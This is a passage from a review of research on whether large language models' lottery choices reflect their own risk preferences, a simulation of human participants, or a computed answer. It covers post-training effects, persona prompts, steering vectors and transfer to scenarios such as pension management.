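Comparing a few models on a few gambles can't easily separate the effect of training from other factors. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger test, Psych-201, from transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million recorded answers. Some of the answers are choices between lotteries, and at least one study measures risk attitudes with a list of choices, as Holt and Laury did.

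Each transcript covers one person's whole session, from the instructions to the last answer. The model reads it up to a point where the participant responded and assigns probabilities to the possible responses. Its score is its log loss on the participant's actual response, which is also the measure used to train base models. Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions.

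The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. Binz and colleagues measure the difference as an effect size d, the gap in average loss divided by the typical variation in loss. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so the decline in human-likeness is modest, though very consistent. It was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The averages cover many kinds of experiments, from memory tests to word recognition, so the figure for gambles alone could be higher or lower.

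The gap has grown over time. For Qwen's instruction-following models, d was 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people.

The post-trained models did worse on log loss, and Binz and colleagues found that their top answers also matched the participants' answers less often. Overconfidence alone might explain the worse log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but it would not change which answer a model ranks first.

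These scores measure how well a model predicts people's choices when the text in front of it is plainly a record of somebody's answers, not what the model chooses by default. A post-trained model could predict a participant's next choice fairly well and still give a completely different answer when a user asks it about the same gamble. The results do weaken the inference from a base model's training to an assistant's behavior, since post-trained models are measurably worse at the task that this training rewards. Wrapping the transcripts in the usual chat formatting made their predictions worse still, which suggests that the format matters as well as the training.

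Binz and colleagues also put an interview before each transcript that gave details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to the models' predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior. One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier answers, which are more informative than a list of traits. The result concerns predictions about individuals, so a description might still shift a model's answers in the right direction for a whole group.

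Further training can make a model more human-like. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's recorded choices from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On tasks that were not in its training data, it predicted people's choices better than it had before fine-tuning, with an average effect of 0.28, twice the size of the average loss from reasoning training. How closely a model matches people therefore depends on what its developers trained it to do, and a good match in Centaur would not be evidence of an ordinary assistant's attitude to risk.

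### Why another study found the opposite trend

These results seem to contradict Bini and colleagues, who found that newer and larger models give more human-like answers about preferences. They tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024, all post-trained.

Binz and colleagues compare an assistant with its own base model, while Bini and colleagues compare an assistant with a later or larger assistant. Both studies can be right, because if base models keep improving, a new assistant can be more human-like than its predecessor and still trail its own base model by a wider margin.

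Bini and colleagues count an answer as human-like if it departs from expected utility theory in the way most people's answers do. A model that gives this majority answer in all 100 runs gets a perfect score. Log loss, by contrast, would heavily penalize the same certainty wherever a sizable minority of people answered differently.

A perfect score may mean little, as one of their questions, taken from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, shows. In the first scenario, someone has received $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and a coin flip for a further $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer a final amount of $1,500 for certain or a coin flip between $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first scenario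 and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every run. The options have equal expected values, so a model that maximized expected value would still need another way to choose between them. The problem is also among the most famous in the field, and the models may have memorized it.

The evidence for a human-like trend on gambles in general is weak. Bini and colleagues asked models six preference questions, three of which test parts of prospect theory. The four largest models gave the human-like answer in a majority of runs for only five of the 12 combinations of model and prospect theory question, compared with ten of 12 for the other three questions. None of the four gave the human pattern in any of 100 runs on the question about how people distort probabilities.

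The statistical support is also weaker than thousands of answers would normally provide, because the answers come from so few questions. Moving to a newer model generation raised the chance of a human-like answer by 27 percentage points, and moving to a larger model raised it by 21 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

The one real disagreement is over what makes models' preferences more human-like. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback does, but they didn't test this, and Binz and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training suggests the opposite. The later models in Marks and Vollberg's study don't continue the trend toward human-like preferences either, since most of them largely followed expected value and showed little loss aversion.

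### One chooser or a population

People differ in their choices, so a model can match the average or majority choice without matching the group as a whole. When Liu and colleagues' models chose for themselves, the smallest, Llama 3 8B, came closest to the human percentages, with a squared error of 0.09 when answering directly, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o reasoning step by step. Yet GPT-4o's choices correlated more strongly with the human ones, at 0.61 against 0.40. Llama's answers varied from run to run, whereas GPT-4o gave a single answer per problem, which counts as 0% or 100%. Liu and colleagues collected only one because, in a trial on 1,000 problems, the models' answers did not vary when they reasoned first.

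A model's answers can vary between runs without resembling the answers of a group of people. Suppose a model takes the safe option in 70% of runs on each of two similar gambles. If the model is a single chooser whose answers vary independently at random, it will take the safe option on both gambles in 49% of runs (0.7 × 0.7). If each run instead simulates someone from a population in which 70% of people always play safe and 30% always gamble, the model will take the safe option on both in 70% of runs.

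Most populations lie somewhere in between. Let p_i be the probability that person i takes the safe option, assume that it is the same for both gambles, and write p̄ for its average across people. The share who are safe both times is the average of p_i²:

P(safe on both) = p̄² + Var(p_i)

The share therefore exceeds 49% by the variance of p_i, which measures how much people differ in their caution. If half the population chooses the safe option 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the variance is 0.04 and 53% choose the safe option both times. Among real people, such differences persist across tasks. In Oprea's experiment, people who departed further from expected value in the lotteries also did so in the riskless mirrors. In a faithful simulation of a group, the share should therefore exceed 49%.

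The test requires varied answers, which many models don't give. For the four largest models in Bini and colleagues' study, all 100 runs fell into the same category in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and preference question. If a model picks the safe option every time, its answers can't distinguish one chooser from a population of identical choosers. Researchers can also remove variation themselves. Song and colleagues ran each question three times per simulated participant and kept the majority answer, so an option chosen in 70% of runs would be recorded as the answer about 78% of the time.

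Pairing the two answers is a harder problem. If a researcher asks about the gambles in separate calls, nothing connects the first answer to the second. Even a perfect simulator of the divided population would score about 49%, because it would in effect draw a new participant for each call. Any model would get the same result, so researchers would learn nothing from it.

Both gambles therefore have to appear in the same conversation, so that the model's first answer is in its context when it gives the second. A simulator needs that first answer because it generates one token at a time and doesn't have to select a participant in advance. If the first answer is "safe", a cautious participant becomes more likely, and so does another safe answer. In the population where each person chooses the safe option either 90% or 50% of the time, the chance of a second safe answer rises from 70% to 0.53/0.70,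 or 76%. In the population of fixed types, it rises to 100%.

But a single chooser could also score 70% by repeating its first answer, either to be consistent or because the model copies the letter it has just written. A model that alternates between safe and risky answers to balance them could score below 49% even if it was simulating a varied group.

Earlier answers made a large difference in Marks and Vollberg's data. When Kimi K2.5 answered every question in a separate prompt, a single set of prospect theory preferences predicted 93% of its choices across 30 runs. When the prompt included its previous ratings and choices, a single set predicted only 76%. Its ratings of how gains and losses would feel also diverged between runs, rising in proportion to the amount in some runs and nearly reaching the maximum even for small amounts in others.

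The 30 runs had come to look more like 30 different people, but there is no evidence that they differed in the ways real people do. Small random differences in the first few answers could have grown as the model kept rereading them. GPT-5 Nano's choices were equally predictable with and without the history, at 91%, so the effect also depends on the model. In their second experiment, Marks and Vollberg left past choices out of the history so that a model couldn't fall into a habit over a series of similar gambles.

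To detect simple copying, the researcher could tell the model that a coin flip, not the participant, had decided the first answer. That answer would carry no information about the participant's caution, so a simulator should return to 70% on the second gamble, while a model that copies would still lean toward the first answer. This control would not detect a chooser that sticks only to decisions it made itself. For that, the researcher could write detailed descriptions of many different people and, for each one, ask about the two gambles in separate calls. Neither answer could then influence the other, so any excess over 49% would have to come from the descriptions.

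## Whether the answers change with the person the question is about

A researcher can keep a gamble fixed and change only the person whose choice the question asks about. If a model's default choice is a forecast of what survey participants would choose, it should match the model's answer when a researcher asks for that forecast directly. It should also change when the prompt includes new information about the participants.

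### Three wordings of one gamble

A researcher could ask a model about a choice between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $24. In separate conversations, she would ask which option the model chooses, which one a typical participant would choose, and which one a person should choose. She would then tell the model that most people in a new study took the gamble, and ask again for its own choice.

| Reading | Answers that should agree | Own choice after the news that most people gamble |
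|---|---|---|
| Own disposition | None have to | Stays the same |
| Simulated respondent | "You" and "typical participant" | Moves to the gamble |
| Correct answer | "You" and "should" | Stays with the gamble |
| Adviser | "You" and "should" | Stays the same |

Agreement between a model's answers for "you" and for a "typical participant" is weak evidence of simulation, because people show it too. *HumanStudy-Bench* includes a 1977 experiment in which Stanford undergraduates made a choice and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. Students who made a given choice tended to rate it as more common than students who chose differently did. A model whose two answers agree could likewise be projecting its own preference onto others.

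A difference between the lotteries a model says it would choose and the ones it says someone else should choose is also ambiguous evidence of its own preferences. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) found that people are most often more risk averse when choosing for others than for themselves. A model that recommends safer lotteries than it chooses may be imitating that pattern.

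The new information helps because projection runs from the model's own choice to its forecast, while simulation runs the other way. Suppose the news lowers the model's forecast of people choosing A from 70% to 40%, and the model's own rate of choosing A falls from 70% to 55%. Its choice has then moved half as far as its forecast:

F = change in own choice / change in forecast = 15/30 = 0.5

A pure forecaster would have an F of 1, and a chooser with fixed preferences would have an F of 0. The news has to push the forecast past 50%, because many post-trained models always give the more likely answer and would otherwise answer A both before and after the news.

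Intermediate values are harder to interpret. A chooser with its own preferences may still learn from other people's choices, as a tourist does when picking the busier of two restaurants. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found signs that nine models use other people's choices as information in this way. But when a question states every payoff and probability, other people's choices give the model no new information about the gamble.

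### Published pieces of the test

No published study appears to have tested all three wordings on the same gamble. Liu, Geng and colleagues came closest in 2024. They tested the first two and found that models' forecasts of people's choices and the models' own choices followed expected value to nearly the same degree. Other studies compare wordings on questions that aren't about gambles.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a model decided how much of £97 to give to charity. It gave all £97 in 20 of 20 queries, both when the prompt made it a participant and when the prompt made it an adviser. When it advised real people in conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so £97 looks like a poor forecast of what a participant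 would give. Although both prompts produced the same answer, that answer did not predict the model's advice to real users.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a conformity experiment in which one phrase in the prompt can make a model act as a participant in a study. In Solomon Asch's original study, several actors gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants went along with them. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, three open-weight models almost never followed the group. When the prompt said that the model was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, GPT-OSS-120b stated the correct answer but then followed the group in 83% of critical trials. The two Llama models still didn't conform.

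By default, GPT-OSS-120b didn't answer as Asch's participants had, and when asked to play one, it exaggerated their behavior. If lottery questions work the same way, a researcher who opens a prompt with "You are a participant in a decision-making study" may be prompting a simulation and reporting it as the model's own preference.

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested models on two economic tasks closer to gambling: bidding in an auction and deciding how much stock a shop should order before it knows the demand. Here too, models given no further instruction behaved unlike people, settling on stable, conservative strategies.

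First-person wording may also make a model harder to redirect. *CLASH* (2025) posed high-stakes dilemmas in the first and third person and tested how far models' judgments moved when the person in the dilemma held different values. In most settings, judgments moved more in the third person. However, steering toward safety over self-esteem worked better in the first person, probably because training had already emphasized safety. If a model always answered "I" and "they" questions from the same forecast, the wording shouldn't matter much. But these are moral dilemmas, not lottery choices, and a model can take the "I" in a dilemma to be the user.

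### Telling a model what other people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) carried out the second half of the test in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B how people had chosen, then asked each model what it would choose. They ran 100 fresh conversations per model and condition.

Their first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. Half of the prompts included a report that people prefer Tenits, for example by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, and the other half included the reverse. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas at even odds. Because the lottery is worth 10 either way, this tests preference for a currency more than preference for risk. When the sure sum was also 10, the reported preference influenced the choice in 37.5% of the conversations.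 When the sure sum was 5, so that following the reported preference cost half the money, it influenced the choice in 17%.

In the second study, the reported choices gave no evidence of a preference between the currencies. People had taken 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies were equal. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every conversation that people preferred it. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat this as copying without logic. But their prompt encourages the inference, because it introduces the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently." A reader who trusts that statement will take the choices as examples of a preference, even if the numbers don't support one.

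The third study is the most useful for the dispute over lotteries. It offered coin flips that win $6 or lose between $2 and $7, and described a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss averse or *gain seeking*, meaning that gains counted for more than losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated lambda from the smallest loss a model refused and the largest it accepted. A model that accepts a possible loss of $5 and refuses one of $6 gets

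λ = (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10

so a chooser who follows expected value, and declines the flip when gain and loss are equal, already scores 1.10. The same formula gives the score of a model that simply repeats the majority's answers. (People in the loss-averse experiment split evenly over the $3 loss, and the table assumes that the copying model accepts it.)

| What the prompt reported | λ from copying the majority | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
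|---|---|---|---|
| People are loss averse | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.22 to 1.26 |
| People are gain seeking | 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 1.07 |

Qwen copied the majority almost perfectly. GPT-4o moved about a fifth as far toward the majority as a perfect copier would, and otherwise stayed near expected value. If each model's forecast matched the reported majority, F was close to 1 for Qwen and about 0.2 for GPT-4o. Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't ask for forecasts, so this assumption is untested.

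The stated size of the fictitious experiment, 43 people in some prompts and 10,583 in others, made almost no difference to Qwen's answers. A careful forecaster of people in general would give the larger study more weight. If her existing beliefs count as much as data from k people, a new study of n people should move her forecast n/(n + k) of the way to its result. With k = 100, that is 30% of the way for the small study and 99% for the large one. Qwen moved all the way for both. It may have been predicting the choices of that experiment's participants, for whom the sample size is irrelevant, or repeating the pattern in its prompt. The prompt is unclear about whose choices to give, because it asks whether "you" would accept lotteries in which "they" win or lose.

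The fourth study replaced the invented experiments with the abstracts of three real meta-analyses. Brown and colleagues' abstract reports strong loss aversion, with a mean lambda of 1.96. Another, by Walasek and co-authors, reports 1.31, and a re-analysis by Yechiam himself and a co-author reports 1.07. GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09 with no text, 1.79 after reading Brown and colleagues' abstract, and 1.04 after reading the abstract of Yechiam's re-analysis. The full text of Brown and colleagues' paper raised lambda less than the abstract did, to 1.52.

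The instructions in the prompts considerably weaken these figures as evidence that GPT-4o's attitude to losses follows its beliefs about people. The prompts with an abstract told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below." The only relevant information was how people treat losses, so a model that followed this instruction could hardly avoid answering as those people would. The prompt without an abstract had no such restriction.

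Qwen moved only from 1.05 to 1.17 in this study, although it had copied the fictitious participants almost exactly. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, changing little in response to a list of choices but following a summary. If the models were consistently forecasting people's choices, they should have responded strongly to both kinds of evidence. The results fit better with models that respond to whatever each prompt seems to require.

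Yechiam and Tarabeih also describe GPT-4o's starting value of 1.09 as slight loss aversion. By their formula, a model that maximized expected value and refused to gamble on ties would get almost exactly the same value. GPT-4o's training data surely included the textbook account of loss aversion many times, yet its choices resembled that account only after an abstract was added to the prompt. This is evidence against the idea that its default choices repeat what the literature says about participants, though the model may still have been predicting the choices of less loss-averse people.

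Cost limited the copying in the currency studies but had a less regular effect on the coin flips. GPT-4o responded most to the reported behavior when the loss was $5, where refusing gives up 50 cents of expected value, and less when the loss was $6, where refusing costs nothing. In a follow-up, GPT-4o judged all the lotteries together instead of one after another, and the reported behavior then mattered only when gain and loss were equal. Seeing the whole list seems to have led GPT-4o to calculate expected values and to follow human behavior only when accepting and refusing were worth the same.

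Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may copy less, but they still respond to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium one when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a practical purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction. But in the ten models whose weights on price and quality the researchers could measure, those weights changed as a theory of human choice predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue.

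### Characters who are cautious in words but not in gambles

Persona prompts change the person more directly. A model that simulates people well should choose cautiously when it plays a cautious person. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with two small open-weight models and 400 invented people, half of them women. They asked each model to classify each person's attitude to risk and, answering as that person, to divide $10 between a stock fund and Treasury notes and to choose between gambles and sure amounts.

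| Measure | Llama 3 8B, men | Llama 3 8B, women | OLMo 2 7B, men | OLMo 2 7B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share classed as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Amount put into stocks | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Lambda fitted to gambles | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The difference between men and women is very large in the first row, modest in the second and absent in the third. Age shows a similar pattern. The first row exaggerates what the models had learned because the researchers always took the most likely answer, which can turn a slight tendency into nearly unanimous answers.

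The gamble prompts also printed each lottery's expected value, which may have led OLMo to ignore the character and choose by that number. This doesn't explain Llama's answers, because its fitted curve for gains bends toward risk seeking and it gave losses only about half the weight of gains. Although Llama had learned what people say about women and money and described most women as risk-averse, it made risk-seeking choices when it picked lotteries for them.

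The conference version, published later that year (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), adds a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show the caution that suits each persona. It reaches the same conclusion, that models do reasonably well in simple situations and worse in complex economic decisions. It also reports that further training improved the parameters for losses. In the earlier version, the training labels came from the first task, so a character the model had classed as risk-averse served as an example of a risk-averse person. Such training can make a model's gambles consistent with its stereotypes, but it adds no information about how real women or older people gamble.

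*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds as one of three characters. The Poor character played 37.4 rounds on average, the Middle-income character 7.8, and the Rich character 1.1. Every one of the Poor character's sessions lasted longer than the Rich character's longest. The three characters ranked in the same order on a fair machine, on one where the player lost an average of 30 cents per dollar staked, and on one whose odds improved after losses.

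Dubedy says that GPT-4.1 reproduced the signature of prospect theory without being told to. But Dubedy's prompts instructed the Rich character, who had $10,000, to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the Poor character, who had $50, to "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." The model mostly followed these instructions. Dubedy replies that the prompts didn't specify how long to play or how often to adopt a risk-seeking strategy. That is true, but they did indicate which character should take more risk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poverty from the effect of the goal. Dubedy also concedes that the model may be reproducing a stereotype of rich and poor people.

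Every version of the experiment included a character, so the results don't show how GPT-4.1 chooses without one. Mikaelson and colleagues found its default choices to be mildly risk averse.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that changing a character's personality traits, above all openness to experience, shifted several models' appetite for risk. In the more advanced models, the shifts resembled the links between personality and risk-taking in people, while less advanced models were inconsistent.

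### What steerability shows

Writers on both sides treat these shifts as support for their view. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) takes the effect of personas on a model's preferences as a sign that models contain latent decision-making patterns. An advocate of the simulated-respondent view can cite the same effect as proof that models simulate people.

Answers that change with the persona show that models can simulate people, if sometimes crudely. They don't show how models choose when the prompt doesn't ask them to simulate anyone. Two models could respond identically to every persona prompt and still make opposite choices when given no persona.

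Many personas also tell the model how to choose more than they describe a person. The "risky" character in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) leans "toward the bolder option" whenever a choice involves risk. The "risk-averse" one believes in picking the highest average payoff and weighing gains and losses evenly, which is risk neutrality. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had models and people play games about racing to develop AI, concludes that an assigned risk persona works as a prominent instruction and isn't comparable to a lasting human disposition.

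A model's choices can be about as consistent with an assigned persona as without one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models divide 100 points between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out, in 25 rounds with different exchange rates. They scored each set of choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could explain all of them. With no persona, the four models averaged between 0.95 and 1. Assigning personas of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups, education levels and occupations didn't change the scores significantly. In a second set of games, which included one about risk, personas did change the models' preferences.

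Personas could still help to test the default. If a model without a persona is simulating an unspecified participant, its choices should match the average of its choices as the different people who might be taking part:

P(A | no persona) = Σ w_k P(A | persona k)

where w_k is the share of persona k in the population. Suppose the model chooses the sure $10 in 90% of runs as a cautious person and in 30% as a bold one, and believes that two thirds of participants are cautious. As an unspecified participant, it should choose the sure $10 in 70% of runs. A default of 5% would count against the simulated-respondent view, whether or not the model is right about people. The researcher would have to use the model's own estimate of the shares, and to read the probabilities of A and B directly where the model's answers don't vary.

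Nobody seems to have run this test on gambles, and the nearest results disagree. In Horton and colleagues' games about dividing money, a mix of personas predicted people's choices much better than the default did. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, found that personas made predictions worse. They used 1,000 choices between lotteries described without numbers, for example as appealing to people who enjoy the excitement of a larger gain. They compared models given no persona with models given ten personalities based on a psychological theory of choice, and adjusted both sets of answers to fit human data. On new lotteries, the squared error was 0.0170 without personas and 0.0220 with them, or typical errors of about 13 and 15 percentage points in the share of people choosing an option.

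These lotteries require almost no calculation, and the model's default choices were quite informative about what people would do. This supports the simulated-respondent view more than most results with numerical gambles do. However, the ten personalities represented theoretical tendencies, such as sensitivity to losses, rather than a cross-section of the participants, so their failure doesn't show that the default is an average over real people.

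### A direction for risk inside a model

A model's internal activity might show whose preference it expresses if prompts can't. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a representation of risk preference in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

They first measured the model's preferences with a kind of tournament. Gemma chose between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The winner stayed and met a new random gamble, for 3,000 rounds. Suppose that every gamble z has a strength π(z), and that a challenger z′ beats the current winner z with probability π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′)). If the tournament holds each gamble in proportion to its strength, then the rate at which z gives way to z′ is proportional to

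π(z) · π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

This expression is the same with z and z′ swapped, so replacements in the two directions balance and the proportions stay the same. A gamble that wins three quarters of its matches against another will therefore be the current winner three times as often as the other. The record of winners shows what Gemma prefers, and the researchers don't need to assume a formula for utility.

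Next, the researchers asked Gemma to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its internal activity. They used regression to find the combination of internal numbers that best predicted the strengths from the tournament. They then added multiples of this combination, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it answered other questions.

Adding the vector made Gemma choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. The test questions were four standard gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. A vector made by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect, so associations with words about risk don't explain the result.

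Vectors from the same procedure also had effects beyond gambles. They changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, from bungee jumping to passing off someone else's work as one's own, and they changed its prose. When the researchers pushed Gemma toward risk and had it finish a sentence about stealing a cable connection, it called this "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. An advocate of the own-disposition view would expect a real attitude to risk to have such wide effects, and would not expect a memory of lottery experiments to change opinions about cable theft.

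The vector may instead represent how good an offer looks overall, with attitude to risk as only one component, because the regression predicts how strongly Gemma prefers a gamble, and Gemma presumably prefers gambles with higher average payoffs. The changed ratings also fit poorly with a change in attitude, because steering seems to have altered how dangerous the activities looked, not just how willing Gemma was to accept the danger.

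The vectors also differed by method and by *layer*, one of the successive stages in which the model processes text. Zhu and his co-authors built a second set from the highest sure amount Gemma said it would pay for each gamble. The correlation between the two sets was 0.64 in the last layer, 0.04 in layer 10 and −0.63 in the first layer. The tournament vectors steered choices most easily in layer 39 and risk ratings most easily in layer 8. A single internal setting for risk would have produced more consistent results.

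### "My choice" and "their choice"

All the gamble prompts in this experiment address Gemma as "you", so the results are compatible with both main views. If Gemma was simulating a participant, the vector may represent how willing that participant is to take risks. A small extension would help tell the two views apart. The researcher would find a vector from Gemma's own choices, add it while Gemma predicts what a typical participant would choose, and check whether the prediction changes.

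If Gemma's own choices became bolder while its forecasts of participants' choices stayed the same, the two would have at least partly separate representations. That would be strong evidence against the simulated-respondent view, because a default choice that was a forecast of participants' choices couldn't change unless the forecast did. But the result wouldn't show that the preference belongs to the model in any deeper sense. Gemma might represent participants and the Assistant character separately, and the Assistant's caution could still be that of an adviser.

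If the model's own choice and its forecast of other people's choices moved together, the result would be harder to interpret. The model's choice might itself be a forecast, or the model might be projecting its own preference onto other people, as the Stanford students partly did. Both answers might also depend on something more basic, such as how attractive the gamble looks. Merely comparing a vector for "my choice" with one for "their choice" would have the same problem, because the vectors for two separate preferences would look alike if each mostly tracked expected value.

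The researcher could separate these possibilities by holding constant Gemma's forecast of what participants choose. She would tell Gemma that 70% of participants chose the sure $10, check that it repeats this figure under steering, and then steer its own choice toward risk. If Gemma is simulating a participant, it should still choose the sure $10 in about 70% of runs, because its belief about participants hasn't changed. If it has a risk preference of its own, it should choose the gamble more often. The steering would have to be gentle enough to leave Gemma's reading of the prompt intact, because strong steering could change the answer by making it ignore the 70% figure.

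## Whether lottery choices predict anything else the model does

If lottery choices measure a model's own risk preferences, a model that chooses a sure $10 over a 50% chance of $24 should also tend to choose the safer option when it manages a budget, sets a price or considers a shortcut in someone's code. Psychologists call how well a trait predicts behavior its *predictive validity*. Mata, Frey and colleagues write in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that evidence of predictive validity is lacking even for people's risk preferences.

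### What could stand in for payment

Researchers can't pay a model for its lottery choices. They can only tell it in the prompt that the money is real, and a model that then becomes more cautious may just be imitating people.

Mikaelson and colleagues tried stakes that might matter more to a model than dollars do. They kept their 20-token gamble but told the model what its final token count would determine. In one version, more tokens meant more GPU cores, the hardware that models run on. In another, more tokens meant stronger steering of its later responses toward helpful behavior. In versions where the tokens went to a person, each was worth $10. Of 42 comparisons with the plain gamble, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. GPT-5.6 didn't change. The researchers leave open whether any model took the stakes as real, so it is still best to treat these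 gambles as hypothetical.

A more promising substitute is a choice that affects the task itself by changing the model's remaining budget, score or chance of finishing. For example, an agent that has used its last web search can't run another, whatever it believes about the experiment.

The chance of finishing a job is an unreliable measure of an agent's attitude to risk, though. Suppose an agent needs 20 points to complete a job and can take either 10 points for certain or a 50% chance of 24. Only the gamble can complete the job, so even a very cautious agent should take it. If the agent needs 10 points, the sure option guarantees success, so even a risk seeker should choose it. Because the target determines the choice in both cases, a researcher who wants to learn about the agent's attitude to risk has to reward every point, not just reaching the target.

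*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adapts for language models two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards, a known number of which are loss cards, and decides in advance how many to turn over. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card subtracts a large number of points and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player then loses that money. If one internal representation governs risk-taking, strengthening it should make a model turn over more cards, pump more, and describe itself as more of a risk-taker.

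Even these games can fail to detect a real attitude to risk. Suppose that one card is a loss card costing 100 points and that every other card pays 10. After k gain cards, the next card changes the score on average by

[10 × (31 − k) − 100] / (32 − k)

The expected gain from turning over another card is positive until the player has turned over 21, so a risk-neutral player stops there. A 22nd card makes no difference on average. A player with an r of 0.5 and a starting balance of 100 points would stop at 20, only one card earlier. With these payoffs, a model's answers to Holt and Laury's list could reflect a lasting disposition and still predict almost nothing about how many cards it turns over.

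### From lotteries to pension funds

Mikaelson and colleagues' full set of 21 conditions comes closest to a direct test on risk. Eight are versions of the token gamble. The other 13 are short scenarios, some about medicine, farming or investment and others about an AI system's own computing power or autonomy. Because the amounts differ, the researchers first measured how each model responds to bare gambles with various averages and spreads. They could then check whether a scenario changed the model's choices from those expected based on the amounts alone.

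For GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only one condition did so. In that condition, the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers and chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year with equal probability. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk averse here, though they were close to risk neutral almost everywhere else. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use lottery answers to choose a model to manage investments.

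Elsewhere the bare gambles predicted these models' choices well, and much better than they predicted older models' choices. Scenarios had shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. The written reasoning suggests why. Most of the older models could work out the expected value but more often chose against it because of the scenario. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. If the reasoning is a fair record of how the models decide, their choices carry over between tasks because they do the same expected-value calculation each time. The correct-answer reading predicts this without assuming that the models have any attitude to risk.

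Claude Opus 5 is an exception among the newest models. In nine of the 13 scenarios, it was more cautious than its bare gambles predicted. In one, the choice was between letting an AI system make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and flipping a coin for either 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the coin flip averages 45. Its stated reasons were that oversight catches its errors and that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. A model that sees little benefit in extra autonomy has little reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk, so the choice may measure how much Opus 5 values autonomy.

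A model's choices can also depend on who receives the payoff. With no stakes attached, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 tokens when it played for itself and 7.8 when it played for a person. Five of the nine models treated recipients differently, and all five were more cautious for a person than for themselves. Since the prompt told them to estimate the person's preferences, the extra caution may be a prediction of how much risk the person would accept. Either way, a client who looked only at Kimi's choices for itself would expect it to take more risk on her behalf than it does.

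Risk estimates don't even carry over reliably to larger versions of the same gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a coin flip that paid either 50% or 150% of its expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at $10. At $10 million, it would take a sure $9.2 million, about 8% less than the expected value, over a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. Constant relative risk aversion assumes that r stays the same as the stakes grow, but these choices imply an r of 0 at $10 and about 0.6 at $10 million.

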